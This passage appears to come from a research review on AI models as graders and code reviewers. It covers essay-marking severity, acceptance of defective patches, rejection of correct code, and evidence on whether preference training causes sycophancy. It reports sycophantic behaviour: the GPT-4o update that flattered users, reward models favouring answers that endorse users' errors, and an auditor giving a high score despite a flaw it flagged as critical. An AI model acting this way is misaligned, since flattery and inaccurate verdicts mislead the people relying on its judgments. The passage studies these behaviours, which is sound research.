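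Across the set-ups, the models gave an essay with a human mark of 50 about 16 points more than the human did, and an essay with an 80 about 13 points fewer. A single academic marked each essay, so some of this difference comes from luck in the human marks. But the models' marks rose by only about 0.04 points for each extra human point. British studies that Corsi and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.47 or higher between two human markers in most cases, so if luck were the only cause, the rise should have been roughly 0.5 points or more.

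Differences in essay quality do not explain why the two university studies disagree. A straight line fitted to the combined marks of Corsi and colleagues' three models matches the human marks at about 60. On that line, a class averaging 66.1 would receive marks about 4.5 points lower than the human marks. This is close to GPT-5.1's result when each essay had its own chat, and far from either model's result when the essays shared a chat.

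### Possible reasons for the conflict

The table shows the range of average gaps between models and human graders, as a share of each scale. A minus sign means severity.

| Study | Work | Most severe | Most lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunkavalli | Brazilian practice essays | −18.9% | +3.0% |
| Sunkavalli | American school essays | −31.4% | −11.6% |
| Rangel and Davalos | American school essays | −9.8% | +5.6% |
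| Corsi and colleagues | British psychology assignments | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Kay and colleagues | British bioscience essays | −3.6% | +7.3% |

Some models grade essays more leniently than others. With the essays and prompt held constant, average scores differed between models by 22% of the scale in Sunkavalli and by 15% in Rangel and Davalos. Models from the same family can differ too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored essays 0.04 points below the human raters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.28 points above. Sunkavalli also found that updating a model changed how severely it graded.

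However, a model's severity can vary between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most severe model on Sunkavalli's English essays but one of the most neutral in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026). The three researchers work at Medly AI, a company that offers automated marking, and used 899 English answers from its mock GCSEs, British exams taken at 16. Two examiners marked each answer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also close to neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest. The answers covered only eight questions, and the two studies differ in their students, criteria and examiners, so any of these could explain why Haiku's severity differed.

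There is little evidence on how severely the newest models grade essays. Rangel and Davalos tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 essays, and both models' scores agreed with the human raters' scores about as closely as human raters' scores agree with one another. They do not report whether either model was lenient or severe, and their estimates are rough because the sample was so small.

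The rubric and the prompt also change how severely a model grades when everything else stays the same. Sunkavalli had eleven models mark 125 of the Portuguese essays again, giving one overall score instead of five separate ones. Some models became stricter and others more generous, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points out of 1,000. Rewording the criteria barely changed the order of the models in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

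In the psychology study, a more detailed rubric did not bring the models' marks closer to the human markers'. The full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points and made no difference to Claude's or GPT's. When the prompt included the usual distribution of marks, GPT-5.4's marks, which were already too low, fell by a further 0.9 points.

The traits a rubric rewards may matter more than its length. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that a model's bias depends on the trait it is scoring, and that models are notably strict on mechanics such as grammar. In the bioscience study, GPT-4o marked content up to 16 points too high and presentation up to 8 points too low. A rubric that weights mechanics more heavily would probably make the same model look stricter.

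*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* suggests that models may hold every writer to the standard of an ideal native speaker because the prompt does not describe the students. Mathew and colleagues gave models some of this information by telling them which school grade the writers were in. Agreement with human raters improved only in some cases.

Kay and colleagues suspect that compression comes from rubrics that separate the top marks only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding", but they did not test a more concrete rubric. Reassuring a model about low marks does not seem to be enough to prevent compression. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) told Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, that a low score would not harm the student. Its scores for 48 practice essays still clustered near the middle, with some inflation. The researchers had assigned the human scores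 for individual traits themselves, so this is a weak test of leniency.

None of these studies isolates the effect of language on grading. The Portuguese and English essays in Sunkavalli's study also differ in their students, tasks, criteria and human graders. Having the models grade the same essays in the original and in translation would come closer to isolating that effect.

In Rangel and Davalos's sample, human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. A formula that used only length, fitted to 100 human scores, agreed with the human raters better than any of the 18 models did without such fitting. The raters may have rewarded length itself, in which case the models' scores could be closer to what the rubric asks for, or the longer essays may have been better developed.

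At university level, it seems to be the models that overvalue length. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, an account of the psychology study, lists length among the features that earned higher marks from the models. None of the studies varied an essay's length while keeping the quality of its argument constant, so they cannot separate the effects of length and quality.

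The human markers' standards could explain much of the conflict, but no study has isolated them either. With the same models and prompts, the models' combined marks in the psychology study differed from the human marks by an average of 8.3 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge account suggests that the narrower range of Cambridge marks made them easier to match, but Corsi and colleagues' own analysis attributes only 12% of the difference to the mix of marks. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the markers' conventions. The Cambridge students also wrote in exam halls, while the Manchester students submitted coursework, although the type of assessment did not predict the size of the errors within a university. Having markers from each university grade the other's essays would show how much of the difference comes from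 their standards.

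## Code review and missed defects

Grades for essays and papers depend on human standards, but code can be checked more objectively by running it. If a model approves a program that fails a fair test, it has missed or excused a defect, even if human reviewers would have been just as lenient. However, some tests are too weak to catch broken code, or so strict that they reject code that does everything the task requires.

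Code reviewers mostly give verdicts, so the true positive rate and true negative rate describe them better than an average score. Several of the studies below instead report the share of defective code that a reviewer accepts, which is one minus its true negative rate, or the share of correct code that it rejects, which is one minus its true positive rate.

### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues used 366 faulty programs from 69 Python assignments for beginners. Fourteen models wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes, and then each model judged every comment as valid or invalid. This included the model's own comments, which are not third-party work but were only a small part of the total. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found 5,520 valid and 453 invalid. About four in five of the invalid comments made an incorrect suggestion, and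 the rest referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

The table applies the rates described earlier (96% of valid comments accepted, 25% of invalid ones rejected) to the experts' counts. It compares the outcome with the results for a hypothetical judge that accepts every comment and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the most invalid comments.

| Judge | Valid accepted (of 5,520) | Invalid rejected (of 453) | Accuracy | Mean of the two rates |
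| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 5,520 | 0 | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| Rates of 96% and 25% | 5,299 | 113 | 90.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.8% and 53.5%) | 4,626 | 242 | 81.5% | 68.7% |

Accuracy ranks the three in the wrong order for finding bad feedback. Valid comments outnumber invalid ones by about twelve to one, so a one-point change in true positive rate affects accuracy about as much as a twelve-point change in true negative rate. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates, weights them equally and reverses the order.

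Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly rejected 242 invalid comments but also rejected roughly 890 valid ones, so nearly four in five of its rejections were mistakes. A teacher who had to check every rejected comment by hand might reasonably prefer a more lenient judge.

A pool of mostly good work also limits how far leniency can inflate an estimate. Experts found 92.8% of the comments by the model Qwen Coder Plus valid, so no judge could overestimate that figure by more than 7.2 points. The largest error any judge made on the six labelled models was an underestimate of 17.6 points, when one judge put Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%.

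The fourteen judges tended to miss the same invalid comments. Jain and colleagues give two figures, 26% and 29%, for the share of invalid comments that no judge rejected. If each judge had independently rejected a random 20% of the invalid comments, that share would have been only about 4%. Voting therefore helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent, and a correction fitted to human labels worked better.

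Some of the leniency may come from the prompt, which attributed the comments and a corrected program to a teaching assistant. The prompt asked the judge to pinpoint "the changes made to correct those mistakes", wording that assumes the assistant's program was right, though it also warned that the comments might be invalid. Every judge received this framing, so the study cannot show how much difference it made. The models are also old; the newest is from the Gemini 2.5 generation.

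### Accepting when unsure

Before these results appeared, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had suggested in *Judging the Judges* that models say "correct" when they are in doubt, which would explain high acceptance of both good and bad work. They had nine models answer 400 trivia questions and asked eleven models to mark the answers against a list of correct ones. Human markers agreed with one another on more than 98% of answers, so the right verdict was rarely in dispute.

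One study assumed that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability *p* and otherwise says "correct" with probability *q*. A judge with no lean either way would have a *q* of 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, had a *p* of 0.87 and a *q* of 0.69. Most of the other models with reported estimates had a *q* above 0.8. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, at 0.19.

These two numbers are the true positive and true negative rates in another form:

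true positive rate = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

true negative rate = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

Adding the two lines gives *p* = TPR + TNR − 1, which is the slope *b* from the first section. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% has a *p* of 0.21 and a *q* of 0.95. Any judge that does better than guessing can be described this way, with "doubt" as the name for the cases that *p* leaves over, so a high *q* does not show that the judge was in doubt. A direct test would need a separate measure of the model's confidence, which this analysis did not include.

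Thakur and colleagues also conclude that small models lean towards "correct" more than large ones do, but their estimates barely support this. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both had a *q* of 0.82, and the largest Llama 2 model had a higher *q* than the middle-sized one.

When grading trivia answers, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete, such as "Edward" where the answer was Edward VI. So it was lenient mostly towards near misses. Overall, its estimated true positive rate was 96% and its estimated true negative rate was 91%. The true positive rate matches that of the judges of student feedback. The true negative rate is far higher than theirs, perhaps because the trivia prompt contained the right answer.

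### Patches that pass the tests

In software, tests stop the obvious failures first, so reviewers mostly have to catch near misses. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied patches (proposed code changes) that pass one set of tests but fail a stricter one. AI coding agents wrote the patches when they tried to resolve reported issues in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issues and the first set of tests come from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests come from a later project, SWE-ABS, which derived them from Django's official fixes.

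Three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewer could read the whole codebase, run commands and write its own tests, but it could not access the internet, the official fix or the stricter tests. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

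Shen and colleagues count 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones at every effort level. The table gives the two rates for all three models.

| Model | Effort | True negative rate | True positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 94% |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 53% | 94% |
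| Opus 5.5 | High | 55% | 94% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 94% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 40% | 91% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 51% | 91% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 94% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 36% | 80% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 49% | 89% |

More effort led the reviewers to reject more wrong patches, without making Opus or Sonnet much more likely to reject correct ones. Stricter standards alone would have increased rejections of correct patches too, so the extra effort seems to have made these two models better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. The evidence is strongest for Opus, for which the researchers had preregistered their hypotheses. At high effort, Opus rejected 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it had rejected at low effort. The Sonnet and Haiku figures count 15 reviews with no usable verdict as rejections.

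In the SWE-ABS data, about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fails the stricter ones. At that rate, 167 of 1,000 such patches would be wrong. Opus at high effort would accept about 76 of those and reject about 48 of the 833 correct ones, so the share of correct patches would rise from 83% before review to 91% among those it accepted. At low effort, it would accept about 112 of the wrong patches.

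These rates probably understate how well the models find ordinary bugs, because every wrong patch in the sample had already passed one set of tests. The labels are also open to dispute. After collecting the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked every patch against written rules and changed eleven labels, eight of them from wrong to correct. Corrections made after the reviews are collected can favour the reviewer, but the conclusions about effort were the same with the original labels.

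A larger doubt is that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check behaviour that the reported issue does not require. Someone who read only the issue could fairly accept such a patch. Without those 32, Opus has a true negative rate of 43% at low effort and 65% at high effort, but with only 23 patches left, the difference could be due to chance. The issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, and Opus at high effort rejected five of them. Opus 5.5 itself made these classifications and no person checked them, so they may repeat any misreadings from its reviews.

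In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus generated no reasoning before its verdict, and it accepted the patch every time. Twelve of those patches were correct, a much higher share than in the whole sample, so Opus seems to have skipped the reasoning mainly where a patch looked sound. The other 6 were only a small part of the 37 wrong patches that Opus accepted at low effort. Haiku always produced some reasoning but still accepted more wrong patches at low effort than either of the other models.

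Familiarity with the official fix may have contributed too. When Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the text of an issue and asked for the fix, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the issue, evidence that it had seen many of the fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it could reproduce in full, compared with 31% for the other issues. It may have compared a patch with the fix it remembered and overlooked small differences. But the issues whose fix it could reproduce may also have been harder to review, and the two groups contain only 28 and 26 patches.

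### Rejecting correct code

Other code reviewers have made the opposite error. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public collections and paired a correct solution to each with a buggy one. Five models received the task description and one of the programs, which they could not run, and judged whether the code met the requirement.

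One version of the prompt asked only for a yes or no. The longest version also asked the model to explain any "no" and to repair the code. The table gives the results for HumanEval, a collection of 164 Python tasks.

| Model | True positive rate, verdict only | True positive rate, with explanation and fix | True negative rate, verdict only | True negative rate, with explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
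| GPT-4o | 74% | 27% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 64% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% | 66% | 91% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 64% | 51% | 93% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 16% | 83% | 94% |

Even with the short prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The longer prompt made all five models stricter, especially GPT-4o, which went from rejecting 43 of the 164 correct programs to rejecting 120. It also caught the four buggy programs it had missed with the short prompt. For GPT-4o, the request for an explanation alone raised the share of correct programs rejected from 26% to 59%, and adding the request for a fix raised it to 73%. Mistral, by contrast, accepted more of both the correct and the buggy programs when the prompt added only the request for an explanation.

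The prompt asked for the verdict first, so if the models kept to that order, the request for explanations must have changed the verdict before the models wrote any. A prompt that sets out steps for explaining and fixing faults may imply that there are faults to find. Jin and Chen similarly suggest that such prompts push models towards excessive fault-finding.

The researchers also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed a logic error, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that the task did not contain; in 13%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"); and in 12%, it misread the task. Complaints about style were rare. Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a short description can allow more than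 one reading and the researchers counted only the published solution's reading as correct.

Running the code can show that a rejection was unfounded. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they reversed the rejection. The five models' average rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though most models accepted slightly more buggy code. A large improvement was almost guaranteed, however, because a program labelled correct passes the collection's tests by definition. A reviewer of new code would seldom have such a complete set of tests.

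The Django reviewers could run code, and 216 of their 232 rejections included a concrete failing case or the result of a command. They rarely rejected a correct patch, and in 18 of the 27 cases where they did, they pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares. Their prompt also limited the grounds for rejection, and the models were newer, so the ability to run code may not explain the difference. A simpler explanation for the low true negative rates in the Django study is that its defects had already escaped one set of tests, while most defects in the HumanEval programs were easy for the models to spot.

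Recent models can still damage working code when they review it without running it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 competitive programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's work. The reviewer had to return a finished program, either the original or a changed version, so the results show how often a review repaired or broke a program, not how often the reviewer would have rejected it.

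| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's programs lowered the share that worked from 91% to 83%. Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases and found that GPT-5.5 tended to discard a working approach and start again, whereas Claude more often made a small repair. They did not count how often each happened.

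Claude's high initial success rate explains part of the loss. Only ten of its programs failed and could be repaired, while 106 worked and could be broken. If GPT-5.5 had repaired and broken these programs at the same rates as its own, it would have repaired about six and broken about eight, still a small net loss. A reviewer's treatment of correct code matters more when more of the original code is correct.

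### From a noticed flaw to the verdict

A reviewer may notice a defect and still accept the code. In the Django study, two Claude models classified the written feedback in all 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. The feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong in 111 reviews and partly described it in another 64. In 106 reviews, the feedback raised no concerns.

As effort rose, Opus described the defect in a larger share of the wrong patches it accepted, from 11 of 37 at low effort to 14 of 25 at high effort. At high effort, it described the defect in 36 of all 55 wrong patches but rejected only 22 of those 36. Its true negative rate of 55% therefore understates how many defects it found.

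Many of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because a reviewer could describe a behaviour, decide that the issue did not require it, and pass the patch as the prompt instructed. That reading is possible for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. The counts therefore show that Opus often noticed the defect, but they do not show that Opus was wrong to discount it. Shen and colleagues did not classify the reasons for acceptance, and no person checked the models' classifications.

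Jin and Chen found verdicts that are harder to defend, because the models' own explanations contradicted them. They used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported its verdict. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it judged that the code met the requirement but described a fault. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, almost always by rejecting code that its explanation seemed to approve. Contradictions were a small share of the outputs, and some of the faults that Gemini described may not have existed. But when Gemini's comments and verdicts conflicted, the comments were usually more severe. This is the reverse of the pattern described earlier, in which failing exam answers received polite comments.

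The same gap can appear between a list of flaws and a numerical score. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers publish structured packages of claims, code and evidence, along with a record of the approaches they tried and abandoned. An AI auditor reads each package, lists its flaws by severity and scores it from 1 to 5 on six aspects of rigour. To test the auditor, the team built packages from 23 machine-learning papers and planted five flaws in each.

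The auditor found 95 of the 115 flaws. It caught every fabricated claim, every claim that went far beyond its evidence and every claim in favour of an approach that the package recorded as a dead end. It mainly missed experiments that supported no existing claim, finding 5 of 23. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the auditor working from the package's claims, so that it never reached an experiment that no claim mentioned.

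In 22 of the packages, the auditor flagged the claim about the dead end as a critical flaw but still gave a 3 or a 4 for the aspect of rigour that the flaw concerned. Those scores were too high, because the rubric sets a 1 when the record of abandoned approaches contradicts the claims and a 2 when that record is only boilerplate. Liu and colleagues do not report the packages' scores before they planted the flaws, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, the flaws lowered the scores.

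This is stronger evidence that a flaw went uncounted than a wrong number repeated in a paper review, because the auditor had called the flaw critical. It is also harder to explain charitably than the Django patches, where the reviewer might have judged the defect irrelevant. Perhaps the auditor weighed one bad claim against an otherwise sound record, although the rubric does not provide for that. The auditor produced its scores separately from its list of flaws, so the two could disagree. Liu and colleagues recommend computing the scores from the list instead.

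## Preference training as a cause

One explanation for lenient grading is that the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer those that agree with them or flatter them. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, so it gives such answers a high reward. Training the language model on this reward makes it praise its users more. The praise then extends to work that the users did not write, so a stranger's paper gets too high a score.

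Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Raters prefer agreeable answers | People's choices between answers that differ in agreeableness but not in quality |
| Reward models learn this preference | Higher rewards for agreeable answers than for blunt ones that are at least as good |
| Training makes the language model more agreeable | The same model's answers before and after preference training |
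| The habit spreads to third-party work | The same model's grades for such work before and after preference training, alongside reference scores |

The last claim matters most for grading, and researchers have tested it least.

### What raters and reward models favour

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared answers that raters preferred with those they rejected, for 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets of the kind developers use for preference training. They used GPT-4o to label each answer. The preferred answers offered more emotional reassurance and used more indirect language, such as hedged suggestions, but were no more likely to accept a questionable premise in the request or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it.

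So the raters rewarded a gentle tone but not, as far as this test shows, gentler advice. If the same holds for grading, preference training would encourage polite comments more than high scores. The comparison is loose, because preferred answers may have been better in ways unrelated to tone. It may also have missed a preference for answers that accept the user's premise. Models wrote the answers in these datasets, and when Cheng and colleagues tested eight models on other advice questions, the models accepted the premise 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. If nearly every answer in a dataset accepts the premise, raters have little chance to favor or reject answers for doing so.

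*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) controlled for quality more tightly. The researchers wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A model rewrote an answer to each question to add flattery and agreement, then rewrote the result to remove them. The researchers compared these two versions so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting.

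Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority chose the flattering answer about half the time. Three chat models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. With 100 pairs, chance could move the human figure by ten points, which is too little to explain the difference from the chat models. Four reward models trained on public preference data chose flattering answers about as often as people did, though often in different pairs.

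These results fit the explanation badly. If raters' taste for flattery were the source, both people and reward models should have favoured the flattering answers, but only the chat models did so strongly. Their developers may have used raters with different tastes, or the preference may come from another part of their training. The flattery in the test was also heavy-handed, which people may mind more than quiet agreement. In any case, a judge that has to pick one of two answers can't be lenient or severe, because one answer always wins.

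*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) further supports the explanation. It cites earlier evidence that raters are more likely to choose an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Its own experiment used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The answers that endorsed the error earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, while the reward models generally favoured the correction on the rest.

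### From rewards to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues also work out what a tilted reward does to the language model. They assume an idealised form of training, in which the model maximises its reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. For any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreement with the user, their result can be written as

odds after training = odds before training × *R*

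The odds are the share of answers with the trait divided by the share without it. *R* is the average of e^(*β* × reward) over answers with the trait, divided by the same average over answers without it. *β* is how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

If *R* is 3, a model that endorsed users' errors 30% of the time before training will endorse them 56% of the time afterward, but one that endorsed them 2% of the time will reach only 6%. If *R* is 1/3, the 30% falls to 12.5%. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less agreeable, but it has little effect on a model that almost never endorsed errors. Because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can push *R* above 1 when *β* is large, even if flattering answers earn less on average.

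To test the predicted direction, Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. When they chose from more answers, the selected answers endorsed errors more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. They also found that a model with full preference training endorsed errors more often than its predecessor without it.

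According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later. One of the changes had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its behavioural tests had generally looked good, and users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

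This account is somewhat credible because OpenAI can see its own reward signals. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In it, OpenAI doesn't say whether the updated model graded other people's work more generously. The account also suggests that a reward can suppress sycophancy, since the main signal had apparently been doing so.

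Some sycophancy remains in newer models. In a 2026 report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality. The 9% covers conversations that Anthropic's classifier flagged for praise out of proportion to an idea's merit or for other signs of sycophancy, such as giving way when a user objects.

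### Which stage of training

Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Comparing a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with a finished chat model therefore cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. They asked multiple-choice questions and then objected to the model's answer without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version, including those with only supervised fine-tuning, gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. Preference training then made models in the Tülu 3 family less likely to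 give way and models in the OLMo 2 family more likely to.

However, when the user's claim came before the question, every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and did so more for a professor's claim than for one by a stranger who is usually wrong. Pretraining alone can therefore produce behaviour that looks like deference.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reach a different conclusion about base models. They added misleading cues to questions, including a user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer, and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the one the cue suggested. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as a chat model. Three other families showed a similar gap, but the base version of Qwen 2.5 switched 5,580 times, more than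 its chat version. These are raw counts, so a base model that got fewer questions right without the cue had fewer chances to switch.

Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to measurement, because a cue can raise the probability of a wrong answer without changing the model's choice. Measurement can't fully explain it, because in their data base models changed their answers more often than chat models when the claim came first, the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found for most families. The studies also used different cues and prompts, and either difference could matter.

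### From the user's opinion to a stranger's work

All these experiments measure how a model responds to a user's opinion or feelings, or to a cue in the prompt. None has a model grade third-party work, where the prompt often contains no opinion. The formula above still applies, because the trait can be anything, including a generous grade. Preference training will raise the grades for strangers' work if the reward model favours generous grades for it. That could happen because raters saw such grades and preferred the generous ones, or because the reward model extended a preference learned from users' own work. The language model could also generalise leniency from users' own work to strangers' work, even if the reward model does not favour it there.

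Preference training may cause less leniency towards third-party work than towards the user's own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, a rater with no stake in a stranger's essay should have less reason to reward a generous grade. Someone who has to act on the grade may well prefer an accurate one.

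The models that marked student essays harshly had also been through preference training. GPT-4o gave nearly every conference paper a 6 or a 7, yet it rejected most papers when deciding based on human reviews. Preference training alone can't explain why a model is lenient in one task and severe in another. It could still have made scores in both tasks higher than they would otherwise have been, but only a comparison of the same model before and after preference training can show whether it did.

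### Critics before and after training

To test whether preference training causes the leniency, researchers could have one model grade the same third-party work at three points: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. They would compare each version's scores with the reference scores in level, slope and ranking. If preference training is the cause, scores should rise between the second and third versions, especially for weak work. To test whether leniency toward users' own work carries over to third-party work, the researchers could present half of the pieces as the user's own. As a further control, they could train a copy of the model on preference data with any reward for praise removed.

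The main obstacle is that base models follow instructions poorly. If a base model can't match a score of 3 or 8 to the rubric's description of that score, its average score is weak evidence of how lenient it is.

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*. They tested four small open models before and after "alignment", which here means instruction tuning (a form of supervised fine-tuning) plus preference training. Each version scored machine translations in seven language pairs and grammatically corrected sentences from three datasets, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each item's final score was the average of ten attempts. The base models' scores varied widely, while the aligned models' scores clustered around 8 for most language pairs, even though the human scores had quite different distributions.

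A cluster of scores one point below the top of the scale looks like leniency that arrived after pretraining, but the statistics are less clear. Sato and colleagues measured the clustering with kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit in a narrow peak and a few lie far from it. The table shows the number of datasets in which kurtosis, and correlation with human scores, rose after alignment.

| Model | Kurtosis rose (translation) | Kurtosis rose (grammar) | Correlation rose (all datasets) |
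| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 10 |

For translation, kurtosis rose in only 15 of 28 cases. Gemma accounts for nearly half of those rises, including the most extreme, from 0.27 to 128.17 on English–German translations. Sato and colleagues report both 21.05 and 4.21 for aligned Qwen2 on that language pair, but either would be a rise. Despite the clustering, the aligned models usually ranked the work more like people did.

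Kurtosis, like correlation, cannot detect leniency, because neither changes when every score rises by the same amount. The argument for leniency relies on the cluster of scores around 8, but an 8 is lenient only if people gave the same translation a lower score.

The base models are also a doubtful baseline, because their scores may have been partly random. A model that produced random digits would average about 4.5 over ten attempts, and such averages have a kurtosis close to zero, as many of the base models' scores did. The scores can't have been purely random, since they correlated with the human ones at up to 0.74. But some of the move towards 8 may come from models learning to follow the instructions rather than learning to grade leniently.

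Training could also produce such a cluster by making a model more certain of its answers. In multiple-choice tests by Yao and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning and preference training together made the typical gap in log-odds between a model's first and second choices two to twenty times larger. As an invented example, suppose a base model gives a weak paper a 4, 6 or 8 out of 10 with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, for an average of 6.2. If training multiplies the log-odds between these scores by ten, the model gives the paper an 8 about 90% of the time, and the average rises to 7.7. If a strong paper gets an 8, 9 or 10 with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the same change lowers its average from 8.9 to about 8.2. The two averages move closer together and the model grades the weak paper more leniently, even though no rater rewarded a generous grade. Nobody has tested whether this happens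 when models grade.

Better comparisons should be possible because OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 are available at each stage of training, so researchers could separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. They could show base models how the scale works by putting a few scored examples in the prompt, and read the probability of each score instead of having the model write one. They would still have to check that the base model gives better work higher scores before drawing conclusions about leniency.

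### Favourable text in pretraining

A rival explanation is that models learn to be generous in pretraining, because the text they learn from is already favourable. Lee (2026) makes this argument about science in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, citing Fanelli's analysis of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007. The share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers, but in 44% of 71 papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. The difference suggests that selective publication accounts for much of the skew, though researchers may also choose riskier hypotheses when publication is guaranteed.

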